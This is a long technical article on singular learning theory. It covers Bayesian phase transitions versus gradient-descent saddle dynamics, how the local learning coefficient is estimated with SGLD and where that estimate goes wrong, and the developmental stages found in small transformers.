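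The step that did follow the 5-gon, to the 5⁺-gon, shows the difference more clearly. Calculated from the tabulated losses and the prior's constants, the free energy of the 5⁺-gon falls below that of the 5-gon only near n = 1,600. By then the 6-gon has more than a hundred million times the posterior weight of either. A Bayesian learner would therefore never have spent a stage at the 5⁺-gon, even though the transition has a Bayesian antecedent in the hypothesis's sense.

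Gradient descent can also produce stages for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. For example, a network might have two separate parts, each of which multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The correct overall multipliers are 3 for the first part and 1 for the second, the loss is half the sum of the squared errors in these multipliers, and all four weights start at 0.001. Near zero, the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its part, so the weights grow exponentially, at three times the rate in the first part as in the second. If the weights move continuously downhill at a speed equal to the slope, the first multiplier reaches half its final value at time 2.5 and the second at time 6.9. The loss drops from 5 to a plateau at 0.5 and later to zero, and the calculation does not involve the sample size.

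The starting point and the plateau are both near saddles, places where the slope is zero but some direction still leads downhill. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. They proved that, as the initial weights shrink towards zero, the path of gradient descent runs from the saddle at the origin to a saddle where every weight matrix has rank one. They conjectured, with support from numerical experiments, that the path then continues through saddles of increasing rank. When the initial weights are large enough, training starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. The size of the initial weights therefore determines whether these networks learn in stages, but the free energy formula has no term for it.

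Chen and colleagues regard this literature as support because it shows training moving from simple solutions to complex ones. They also cite Abbe and colleagues (2023), who found the same pattern in certain nonlinear models with restricted inputs. The learning coefficient tends to rise with rank, as in Aoyagi's formula for linear networks. But the resemblance does not show that the Bayesian trade-off causes the stages. A saddle is not a local minimum, so the definition of the LLC does not strictly apply there, and a Bayesian learner would favor nearby parameters with lower loss. Both accounts predict a falling loss and a rising LLC, but timing depends on the sample size in the Bayesian account and on the initial weights and the strength of each pattern in the saddle account. Experiments that vary these factors separately would be a better test than more examples of learning in steps.

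The analogy between Bayesian learning and gradient descent still has some basis, because the critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero, shape both. Posterior weight collects around these points, and gradient descent slows down near them. The analogy is also more natural when a model trains on each piece of text only once, because the amount of data then grows with the number of steps. But each step responds only to the current batch and doesn't reweigh all possible solutions against all the data so far. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore use the Bayesian theory as an analogy to guide their method, and they write that the general connection "remains to be understood". They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual than in Chen and colleagues' network, with only brief pauses between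 changes.

### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who had earlier worked on why neural networks generalise, does not share the worry about gradient descent. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he argues that gradient descent is empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling, and roughly like choosing at random among the parameter settings that fit the training data. One commenter replied that the difference matters more than many people realise, and pointed to networks trained on modular addition, which sometimes memorise their examples without finding the general rule. Skalse answered that the memorising solution also has some posterior weight, so it should turn up occasionally, and asked whether it turns up more often than theory predicts. Checking this would be a sensible test of where training ends, but it would not show whether training passes through intermediate solutions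 in the Bayesian order, which an argument about stages requires.

Skalse mainly disputes a different claim, that singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalise. A network can usually express many functions that fit its training data but fail on new data, so an explanation has to show why training tends to find one that works on both. Under the theory, this supposedly happens because low-λ solutions dominate the posterior and are simple functions. Skalse replies that nothing in the theory guarantees that low-λ solutions are simple. He describes a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials and, by his account, favours x⁴ over simpler curves. A commenter was unsure that this example had the coefficients Skalse assigned to it, but agreed that a learner of this kind could exist. Which functions have a low λ depends on how the model maps parameters to functions, and Watanabe's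 theorem holds for any mapping that meets its conditions. Skalse's own explanation for generalisation is that neural networks have exponentially more parameter settings for simple functions than for complex ones.

Murfet answered that he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, apart from gaps such as the one between the posterior and SGD. He agreed that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* granted that Skalse's explanation is closer to practice, but argued that the explanation also belongs to the study of singular models and that researchers could investigate how it relates to λ.

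The exchange does little to weaken the argument for stages, because comparing two regions by their loss and λ does not require a low λ to mean a simple function in any everyday sense. Murfet said the theory's value at that point was in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there.

Another of Skalse's objections does bear on stages. The theorem describes the limit of infinite data, and he doubts that the most degenerate points dominate the posterior under realistic conditions. The cross-shaped landscape u²v² shows how slowly they can come to dominate. If both weights run from −1 to 1 and the loss tolerance is 1/n, where n is the number of data points, then about 18% of the low-loss area has both weights within 0.1 of the centre at n = 10,000, and only about 55% does at n = 100 million. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian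 learning* makes the same point about large networks. It accepts that the formula becomes exact with enough data, but warns that the error at realistic sample sizes could be very large, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. In a network with 18 parameters, the prior's constant alone moved the predicted switch by 156 data points, and nobody knows the corresponding constants for a transformer.

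### Why a falling LLC does not fit the standard picture

According to the two main terms of the formula, additional data can only move a Bayesian learner towards a higher λ. If a new region has a lower λ than the current one and its loss is also lower, it has the lower free energy at every sample size, so the learner would have preferred it from the start. If its loss is higher, additional data make it less attractive. A rising LLC means that each region is less degenerate than the one before, so the description of successive regions as "increasingly degenerate" in one version of Hoogland and colleagues' paper is a slip.

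Yet Hoogland and colleagues observed periods of falling LLC in small transformers, so the standard picture must be incomplete. They note that the smaller terms of the formula may also affect which region the learner favors. Suppose the new region's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is lower by 1, but its constant is higher by 10 because the prior gives that region about 22,000 times less weight. The learner then moves to the new region only after about n = 400, and the loss and λ fall together. Chen and colleagues' analysis allows for such mixed cases but gives no general rule for them.

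The LLC could also fall during training without a Bayesian phase transition. When two regions have the same loss and the constants are equal, the simpler region, with the lower λ, has the lower free energy at every sample size. Gradient descent may still reach the more complex region first and then drift slowly along a level stretch of the landscape to the simpler one. The LLC would then fall while the loss barely changed.

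## How is the coefficient estimated, and when can it be trusted?

Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling parameter values near a checkpoint, averaging their loss, and measuring how far this average lies above the checkpoint's loss. Lau and colleagues designed the method to scale to modern networks. It recovers the known LLC in some simple networks, but in large language models the results depend heavily on the method's settings.

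### From the free energy to an average loss

The draws come from a modified Bayesian posterior, in which the factor e^(−nL(w)) becomes e^(−nβL(w)). The number β is called the inverse temperature. A smaller β lets the draws reach places with a higher loss. Below, a stands for nβ.

The free energy formula still holds with a in place of n, so minus the logarithm of the total weight near the checkpoint w* is about

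a · L(w*) + λ log a − (m−1) log log a + constant

The rate at which this quantity grows with a equals the average loss of the draws. Differentiating each term gives an average loss of L(w*) + λ/a − (m−1)/(a log a). If we subtract L(w*) and multiply by a, we get λ, with an error of (m−1)/log a that disappears when the multiplicity m is 1. This gives the estimator:

estimated LLC = nβ · (average loss of the draws − loss at w*)

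Lau and colleagues derive the estimator from a result Watanabe published in 2013. When β is 1/log n, the average of n · L over the draws matches the leading terms of the free energy, so 1/log n became the standard choice.

When m is larger than 1, the error shrinks very slowly. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculated the estimate for the cross-shaped landscape u²v², whose true λ is 1/2. Even with perfect sampling at a = 10,000, the estimate was 0.43.

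### Running the chains

The definition of the LLC confines the parameters to a small ball around w*, but it is hard to keep a sampler inside such a boundary. Lau and colleagues replace the boundary with a spring-like pull towards w*, with strength γ. They conjecture that this leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it.

The sampling method is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A chain starts at w*, and at every step the program computes the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data and updates the parameters:

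new w = w − (ε/2) · [nβ · gradient + γ · (w − w*)] + noise

The gradient term moves the parameters downhill, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise, which has variance ε for each parameter, keeps them from settling. The program records the batch loss at each step, which the gradient calculation already produces. It discards the early part of the chain, called the burn-in, while the loss is still rising from its starting value. It then averages the remaining losses, often over several independent chains, and puts the average into the estimator.

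Each step takes about as much computation as a training step. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of the Pythia language models, and one estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 processor.

Lau and colleagues found the step size ε to be the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not travel far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the chain diverge. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower relative of SGLD, cancels such errors by rejecting some proposed steps. To detect the errors in SGLD, Lau and colleagues calculate how often MALA would have accepted its steps, and aim for 90–95%. By their explanation, a lower rate calls for a smaller step, but their appendix mistakenly reverses the advice for low and high rates.

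They lengthen the chain until the recorded loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. In their tests on linear networks they discarded the first 90% of each chain. For chains that diverge or slip to a lower loss, they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 while reducing the step size and lengthening the chain. In practice the settings vary enormously:

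| | Linear networks, about 100 million parameters | Transformer, 3.4 million parameters | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Lau and colleagues | Lau and colleagues | Urdshals and colleagues |
| Inverse temperature | nβ ≈ 72,000 | β = 1/log 100 | nβ = 30 |
| Pull γ | 1 | 100 | 300 |
| Step size ε | 0.00000002 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| Chain length | 50,000 steps | 20 chains of 200 draws | 4 chains of 100 steps |

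The value of 72,000 is n/log n for a million data points. For the transformer, the number inside the logarithm is 100, which is also the training batch size. If n is also 100, the transformer's nβ is about 22, close to the value for Pythia.

### A quadratic example

A quadratic loss shows what these settings do. Suppose the excess loss in one direction is ½μx², where x is the distance from w* and μ is the curvature. The loss term and the pull together make the draws follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(aμ + γ). The average excess loss is then ½μ/(aμ + γ), and multiplying by a gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

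½ · aμ/(aμ + γ)

The true contribution is 1/2 for any positive curvature and 0 for none, so a network with curvatures of 10, 1 and 0 has an LLC of exactly 1. With a = 30, ideal sampling gives:

| Curvature μ | True contribution | Estimate, γ = 1 | Estimate, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.115 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The strong pull halves the estimate even though the landscape has not changed. A direction adds more than half of its true value only if its curvature exceeds γ/a, and much flatter directions add almost nothing, as if they were free. For example, a fourth direction with a curvature of 0.01 would raise the true LLC by 0.5 but would raise the estimate by only 0.115 at γ = 1, and by almost nothing at γ = 100. If its curvature later grew from 0.01 to 1, the estimate at γ = 1 would rise by 0.37 while the true LLC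 stayed the same. The estimated LLC can therefore change because of ordinary changes in curvature, which do not affect the exact coefficient.

Nearly flat directions also need the longest chains. With a = 30, γ = 1 and a step size of 0.0001, a direction of curvature 1 reaches about 27% of its final contribution after 100 steps and 95% after 1,000. A direction of curvature 0.01 reaches only 12% after 1,000 steps. The loss can therefore keep rising slowly long after it seems to have levelled off.

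Large steps instead make the estimate too high. For the loss w², whose λ is 1/2, Cai calculated that the estimate rises to 0.526 if each step, before noise is added, covers a tenth of the distance to the minimum, and to 0.556 if it covers a fifth. If each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, the chain diverges.

The estimate also depends on how the network is parameterized, although the exact LLC does not, because rescaling the weights of neighbouring layers changes the curvature of the loss where SGLD samples. Lau and colleagues got stable estimates across eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but only by using the known rescaling factor to adjust each layer's step size by hand.

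### Why an estimate can be negative

An estimate of the coefficient can be negative if the checkpoint is not a minimum, even though the true coefficient can't be, because a looser tolerance never shrinks the low-loss region. At such a checkpoint, the draws move towards lower loss until the pull towards w* balances the slope. Their average loss may end up below the loss at w*, which makes the estimate negative.

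Suppose the loss changes linearly along one direction, by gx, where g is the slope. The draws centre on x = −ag/γ, and the estimate is −a²g²/γ. With a = 30 and a slope of 0.2, this is −36 for γ = 1 and −0.36 for γ = 100. Curvature reduces the error. If the direction also has a curvature of 1, the estimate at γ = 1 is −0.12, compared with 0.48 at a true minimum. A smaller slope may leave the estimate positive but still lowers it.

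Saddles cause a related problem because a direction that curves downwards contributes a negative amount to the estimate. At a = 30 and γ = 1, a curvature of −0.02 contributes −0.75. If the curvature is below −1/30 at these settings, the pull towards w* is too weak to keep the chain nearby.

Checkpoints from the middle of training are rarely at a minimum of the loss. Cai measured how this affects the estimate in five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The ordinary estimate averaged −3,161 after one pass through the training data, crossed zero between the eighth and ninth passes, and reached 253 after 40 passes and 373 after 100. Since λ is never negative, the climb from −3,161 to zero can't reflect growing complexity. Early in training, an LLC curve may rise mainly because the slope of the loss at the checkpoints is becoming gentler.

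Researchers can reduce the problem with a smaller step, a shorter chain or a stronger pull, but each of these also makes the chain explore less of the landscape. Subtracting the lowest loss seen along the chain, instead of the loss at w*, can make the estimate far too high. Cai tried this on the loss w² with noisy measurements and got about 11 instead of 0.5, because the lowest of many noisy readings is usually one with a large negative error, and the estimator multiplies that error by a.

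### Tests against exact values

Deep linear networks provide the strongest test, because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated 545 random networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, and chose the sampler's settings once for each size class. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across this range, including when the researchers first trained each network with SGD instead of starting from a known solution. Some sampling chains diverged and gave no estimate.

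The theoretical value in this comparison was only a lower bound on the correct answer. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the settings that solve the task, but Lau and colleagues measured at solutions chosen at random, where the coefficient may be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) closed this gap in *From Global to Local*. For networks of up to about 100 million parameters, they generated some solutions that have the smallest coefficient. They also generated less degenerate solutions and computed the exact coefficient of each, which was feasible only up to about 10,000 parameters.

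They compared five samplers, each of which could produce estimates that were right on average at some step size. But many of plain SGLD's chains diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. Two adaptive versions, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. RMSPropSGLD scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, and AdamSGLD uses the adjustments from the Adam training method.

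Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured an order-preservation rate, the share of pairs of estimates that are in the same order as the true coefficients. A sampler that doubled every value would score 100%, and one that assigned values at random would score about 50%. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did better than the other samplers over a wider range of step sizes. For an LLC curve, this rate matters more than the average error because a constant bias would not change where the curve rises and falls.

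But the bias varied with how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD estimated the coefficient accurately at the less degenerate solutions and underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated it at the less degenerate solutions. Both errors widen the gap between low and high coefficients, so an estimated curve could put the coefficients in the right order and still exaggerate the size of a change.

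The samplers also differ in how they fail. When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD gives impossible values or none at all, while AdamSGLD gets worse gradually. Hitchcock and Hoogland repeated part of the comparison on attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. SGLD sometimes returned plausible but wrong numbers without an obvious warning, and only RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training. No exact values exist for this transformer, so the result supports the claim that RMSPropSGLD is stable, but not that it is accurate.

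Where the true value is unknown, researchers can at least check that estimates change in the expected direction. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all produced lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though training loss reached zero in most runs. People already believed that these choices favour simpler networks, so the result is reassuring. But the same choices are also thought to favour flatter minima, so the result would fit equally well if the estimate mostly measured curvature.

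Estimates are often repeatable too. Lau and colleagues trained ten transformers from different random starting points and got very similar estimates. This rules out large random errors, but all ten estimates used the same γ and temperature, so they would share any bias from those settings.

### Using the spread instead of the average

Negative estimates come from subtracting the loss at w*, and in 2019 Imai proposed a method that avoids this subtraction. The variance of the draws' losses is about λ/a², so multiplying it by a² gives an estimate of λ.

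Researchers measure losses on small batches, which adds noise. The noise mostly cancels in an average, but it increases a variance, and the factor a² magnifies the increase. In one of Cai's tests, a was 10,000 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002. Even with 64 readings averaged at each point, the noise added 6.25 to a quantity whose true value was about 0.5.

Cai's solution, the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), measures the loss on several fresh batches at each sampled point. It estimates the noise from the differences between these measurements and subtracts that estimate from the total variance. Cai proves that the result is correct on average, whatever path the chain took. SIVE gave 0.58 for the loss w² and 0.43 for u²v², both close to the values Cai calculated for those settings.

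In the MNIST networks, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance after 40 passes through the data. Between passes 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while SIVE, which removes this noise, rose from 180 to 228. The two estimates moved in opposite directions in all five networks.

SIVE removes the noise in the measurements but not the effect of slope. On the purely sloping landscape above, the variance estimate is +a²g²/γ, equal in size and opposite in sign to the error in the ordinary estimate. A large positive value early in training can therefore be as misleading as a negative one. Cai also found that the late rise disappeared after removing the part of the loss variation that a straight line could explain. For this reason, Cai presents SIVE as a measurement at a chosen scale rather than an estimate of the true LLC. The evidence from real networks comes from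 one small design on one dataset.

### What goes wrong in large language models

Urdshals and colleagues list three problems with their Pythia estimates. The most visible is that the estimates are only in the hundreds, for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The true coefficients are unknown and could be far below half the number of parameters, but Urdshals and colleagues call these estimates unrealistic.

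The quadratic example suggests one cause. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute half of its true value, and a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes 0.045 instead of 0.5. In the tests on the largest linear networks, the corresponding threshold was about 0.000014. Curvatures in the two kinds of network are not directly comparable, but the Pythia threshold is about 700,000 times higher, so success in those tests is weak evidence that the Pythia estimates are accurate. The Pythia chains were also very short, which tends to lower the estimates further.

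When nβ is 30, an estimate of 100 means that the average loss of the SGLD draws was 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's. A typical draw therefore gave the correct next token a probability about 28 times lower than the trained model did. λ is defined in the limit of very small loss tolerances, and an increase of 3.3 is far from that limit. The estimates seem to describe how quickly the model's performance degrades when its weights change substantially, which is a different property from λ but may still be informative.

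Sensitivity to temperature is another problem. In theory, the choice of β should not matter, because the estimator multiplies by nβ at the end. But in the quadratic example with γ = 100, raising nβ from 30 to 300 raises the estimate from 0.49 to 0.86. Urdshals and colleagues see such sensitivity in practice and found the theoretically justified value, β = 1/log n, too small for stable estimates. They cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that estimates at different temperatures describe the landscape at different levels of detail.

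No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from a neural network's posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the usual proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N > 1. Other proofs show that the basic algorithm behind SGLD diverges on such landscapes.

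The loss w⁴ shows how this happens. With a = 30, a step size of 0.001 and no pull, a chain that reaches w = 6 jumps past the minimum to about −7, then to about 13, and each further jump is larger. Steps near the minimum don't cause this growth, and the noise has practically no chance of carrying a chain from there to 6. This may be why chains that start at w* and stay close to it work as well as they do in linear networks, but Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the explanation an open problem.

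### Which comparisons can be trusted?

Absolute LLC estimates are trustworthy only where someone has checked them against exact values, and at large scale this has been done only for deep linear networks. An LLC of 300 for a language model means little without the temperature, pull toward the trained weights, step size and chain length used to estimate it.

Rankings are safer if every estimate uses the same settings, because errors that push all the values in the same direction can leave the order intact. This usually rules out comparing models of different sizes, since they need different settings. Urdshals and colleagues had to use a step size more than 300 times smaller for Pythia-6.9B than for Pythia-14M, so a difference between the two models' estimated LLCs could come from the sampler. Ranking different solutions within the same architecture is more reasonable, and some explanations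 depend on it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that a transformer first learns a simpler general method and later replaces it with a more complex and more accurate one. Their argument requires the estimates to rank the two methods correctly by complexity, but it doesn't require the values to be accurate.

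Changes in the estimated coefficient are best supported within a single training run, and Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates only in this way. Architecture, data and sampler settings stay fixed during a run, so many sources of error stay roughly constant. Urdshals and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that all of them do, and there are reasons to doubt it. Slopes become gentler during training, curvatures change, and a step size that suits an early checkpoint may be too large for a later one. The Pythia estimates have one outside check, which is that they rise with the models' resistance to compression.

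In Cai's MNIST networks, four estimates computed from the same chains moved in different directions within one run. Between passes 40 and 100, the ordinary estimate rose by 121 and SIVE rose by 48, while the uncorrected variance fell by 242 and the version that subtracts the lowest loss on the path fell by 26. A researcher with only one of these curves could have concluded that the network was becoming more complex or less complex, depending on the method.

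The most useful safeguard is to repeat the measurement with different settings and see which features of the curve remain. Cai did this with four strengths of pull in each of the five networks. SIVE fell early and rose late in 19 of the 20 cases, but the average late rise ranged from 5.5 to 101, so the direction of the change was much more reliable than its size. If a boundary between developmental stages stays at the same training step under several temperatures and pulls, that is good evidence that the landscape changed then, but a boundary that moves or disappears may be an effect of the sampler.

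## What stages does it find in small transformers?

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* is the most detailed test of stage detection. It covers two small transformers, one trained on ordinary text and the other on regression problems. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC throughout both training runs and used the curves to divide each run into five stages. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that could explain the stages, and found an interpretation for all but the last stage of each run.

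### Two models and two tasks

The language model has two layers with eight attention heads each, and no MLP blocks. It has about 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile. They knew to look for induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues had already found them in models of this design.

The regression model has 51,717 parameters and two layers, each with four heads and a block of neurons. Each sequence follows a hidden rule made up of four multipliers. With multipliers 2, 0, −1 and 1, for example, the input (1, 3, 1, 0) would give the output 1, plus random noise. The model receives eight inputs in turn and must predict each output before it is given the answer. Since every sequence has a new rule, the model can only do well by working out the rule from earlier examples in the same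 sequence, a simple form of in-context learning. Training lasted 500,000 steps.

Training the language model took about 6 hours on an A100 processor, while estimating its LLC at all the checkpoints took about 200 hours. To make the curves smoother, Hoogland and colleagues used the same random noise and batches of data at every checkpoint. This reduces random differences between checkpoints but doesn't remove any bias in the estimates.

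### From a curve to stage boundaries

A stage boundary is a point where the LLC curve levels off. Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates with a Gaussian process, then compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. They place a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, and also wherever it is closer to zero than at the neighbouring checkpoints and smaller than a chosen tolerance.

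The slope crosses zero at every peak and trough, so those boundaries don't depend on the tolerance. But if the curve rises, pauses and rises again, the slope may never reach zero, and whether the pause counts as a boundary depends on the tolerance. Four of the eight boundaries are pauses of this kind, because the LLC moves in the same direction in the stages before and after them. They are at steps 900 and 17,000 in the language run and at steps 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression run.

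The result also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the choice of a logarithmic time scale. Hoogland and colleagues point out that once these settings are set, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgment. They still used some judgment in the language run, where they treated everything after step 17,000 as one stage. The curve could be divided further there, but the estimates were noisy.

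| Stage | End step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What separate tests found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from pairs of tokens (bigrams) |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences (n-grams), use of position |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, in-context learning |
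| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions that ignore the context |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Normalisation weights collapse, less robust to large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
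| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

### What the language model learned

Hoogland and colleagues tested whether the model had learned bigrams by comparing its predictions with how often each token follows any given token in the training data. The match was closest around step 900, where the first stage ends. At that point, the cross-entropy between the two was only 0.3 above its lowest possible value.

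During the second stage, the model began to use the position of each token. The researchers tested this by setting the position information to zero, which barely changed the loss before step 900 but clearly raised it afterwards. They also compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with the average loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model's advantage on common sequences of three and four tokens grew sharply in this stage.

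The induction circuit forms during the third and fourth stages. On sequences of random tokens, two heads in the first layer attended more and more to the previous token throughout both stages. In the fourth stage, two heads in the second layer began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. The model also became much better at predicting the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a sign of in-context learning.

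Some of the preparation for this circuit happened earlier, near the start of the second stage, when the later heads began to read from the part of the residual stream that the earlier heads write to. Hoogland and colleagues detected this change in the weights before they could measure any related change in attention patterns or outputs. The LLC curve has no separate boundary for this change.

The final stage takes up about two thirds of the run, and the loss falls by 0.34, almost twice as much as in the third stage. The model evidently learned something, but neither the tests nor a clear change in the LLC showed what. The improvement could consist of many changes, each too small to produce a plateau.

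### What the regression model learned

Without examples, the regression model's best prediction is zero, because positive and negative outputs are equally likely. The average square of its predictions fell during the first stage and reached a minimum of about 0.1 slightly after the stage ended. The language model similarly spent its first stage learning the best predictions it could make from the current token alone.

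In the second stage, the model learned to use the examples in the sequence, and the LLC rose by 149. Early in the stage, predictions near the start of a sequence got better while those near the end temporarily got worse. From about step 23,000, the advantage of the later predictions over the middle ones stopped growing, although predictions early in the sequence kept improving.

In the third and fourth stages, the model kept improving on typical sequences but became worse on sequences with unusually large inputs, those whose variance was more than about three times as large as in training. Many weights in its final layer normalisation also fell to zero. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in the residual stream to a standard size and then multiplies each one by a learned weight. A weight of zero stops the corresponding number from passing through that step, so the model ended up making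 its predictions from only a few of the 64 numbers available. In the fourth stage, weights also fell to zero in earlier layer normalisations, especially the one before the first attention heads.

The eight interpreted stages amount to about six distinct findings, because the third and fourth language stages are two parts of the formation of one circuit, and the third and fourth regression stages are two parts of one collapse.

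### How much do the matches prove?

Hoogland and colleagues looked for explanations after they had found the boundaries, and they could choose what to measure. Many of their tests came from earlier studies of similar transformers, which limited their choice, but they also devised tests for particular stages. They don't estimate how many matches randomly placed boundaries would have received. Some stages are so long that a match within them is weak evidence. The second regression stage lasts 39,000 steps, and something interpretable would probably have happened in any period that long.

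A change in the model is more convincing evidence for the stages when it falls at a boundary than when it falls inside a stage. The best example is step 900 in the language run, when the model's predictions most closely match bigram statistics, it starts to use position, and its predictions of longer sequences begin to improve. Other changes fit the stages less well. The previous-token heads develop across two stages, and tests on unusually large or small inputs suggest that the second and third regression stages have further substages. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim to have found every interesting change, and they expect only large ones, such as the onset of in-context learning, to have their own plateaus.

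The stage boundaries were fairly consistent across repeated training runs. In five runs of the language model from different random starting points, the first four stages appeared every time, and the last stage split into further stages in three runs. All five stages of the regression model appeared in each of its five runs. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. But the paper shows only loss and LLC curves for the repeated runs, so they support the division into stages more than the interpretations of those stages. The final rise of 3.56 in the regression run is also smaller than the 4.2 by which LLC estimates typically varied when the researchers repeated them with different random numbers.

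A one-layer language model only partly matched the two-layer model. Its bigram match was also closest at step 900, when it began to use position and predict longer sequences. The LLC curve had a boundary there too, but it also had an earlier one at about step 400. The LLC fell between these boundaries, whereas in the two-layer model it rose throughout this period. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why. Models that learn similar things at the same time can therefore have LLC curves with different shapes, so the shape alone isn't enough to identify what a model has learned.

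The vocabulary may also matter. It has only 5,000 tokens, so each common pair appears very often in the data. Hoogland and colleagues think this may have made the plateau at the end of the bigram stage more prominent than it would be with a normal vocabulary.

### Why "drives" left the title

The paper first appeared in 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. The title of a later revision claimed that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, but the published title joins the two with "and". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, though the paper does not explain the change. It describes its results as "suggestive evidence" of a link, and an appendix states that establishing a causal link is beyond the paper's scope.

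The experiments track the LLC and the model's structure in the same runs without changing either one separately, so they don't show that degeneracy drives development. The training data could be responsible for both. Structural changes could also affect the LLC, because forming a new circuit changes the weights and the LLC depends on the weights. To show that degeneracy drives development, researchers would have to alter the degeneracy while keeping the data and task the same, and see whether the next stage came earlier, later or not at all.

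### When the LLC falls

In the regression run, the LLC rises by about 170 over the first two stages and then falls by 56, a third of the gain. When a direction in parameter space goes from contributing fully to the LLC to contributing nothing, the LLC falls by 1/2. The fall is therefore equivalent to about 113 such directions becoming free, in a model with 51,717 parameters.

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse of the normalisation weights explains part of the fall in the estimated LLC. When a normalisation weight is zero, some weights in the next layer no longer affect the output independently, and the freedom to change them lowers the LLC. This argument requires the collapsed weights to be exactly zero. Weights close to zero could also lower the estimate, because at the sampler settings for this model (nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3), a direction contributes less than half its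 full value once its curvature is below about 0.2. The collapse is therefore a plausible explanation for the fall in the estimate, but it is less certain that the true LLC fell by a similar amount.

The small fall in the language model has no comparable explanation. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible and recommend further study of the circuit at that point.

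A simpler model shows more clearly how a fall can accompany a reorganisation. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model reads the unsorted list, then outputs the numbers in ascending order. To choose each number, its heads attend most to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copy it to the output.

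In roughly the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Both then levelled off while the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, each head came to handle its own ranges, and both the LLC and the loss fell. The model therefore became simpler, as measured by the LLC, while also becoming more accurate. The main terms of the free energy formula cannot explain this combination.

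The falls in the LLC don't seem to require weight decay, a common addition to training that pushes weights towards zero. Urdshals and Urdshals removed it and still saw a large fall between steps 1,985 and 10,066, although the heads divided the numbers less cleanly than with it. The regression model's normalisation weights also collapsed without weight decay. Something else about the training method may still favour simpler solutions.

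Dividing the work cannot be the whole explanation. A model with only one head, which has nothing to divide, also showed a slight fall.

### How the training data changed the outcome

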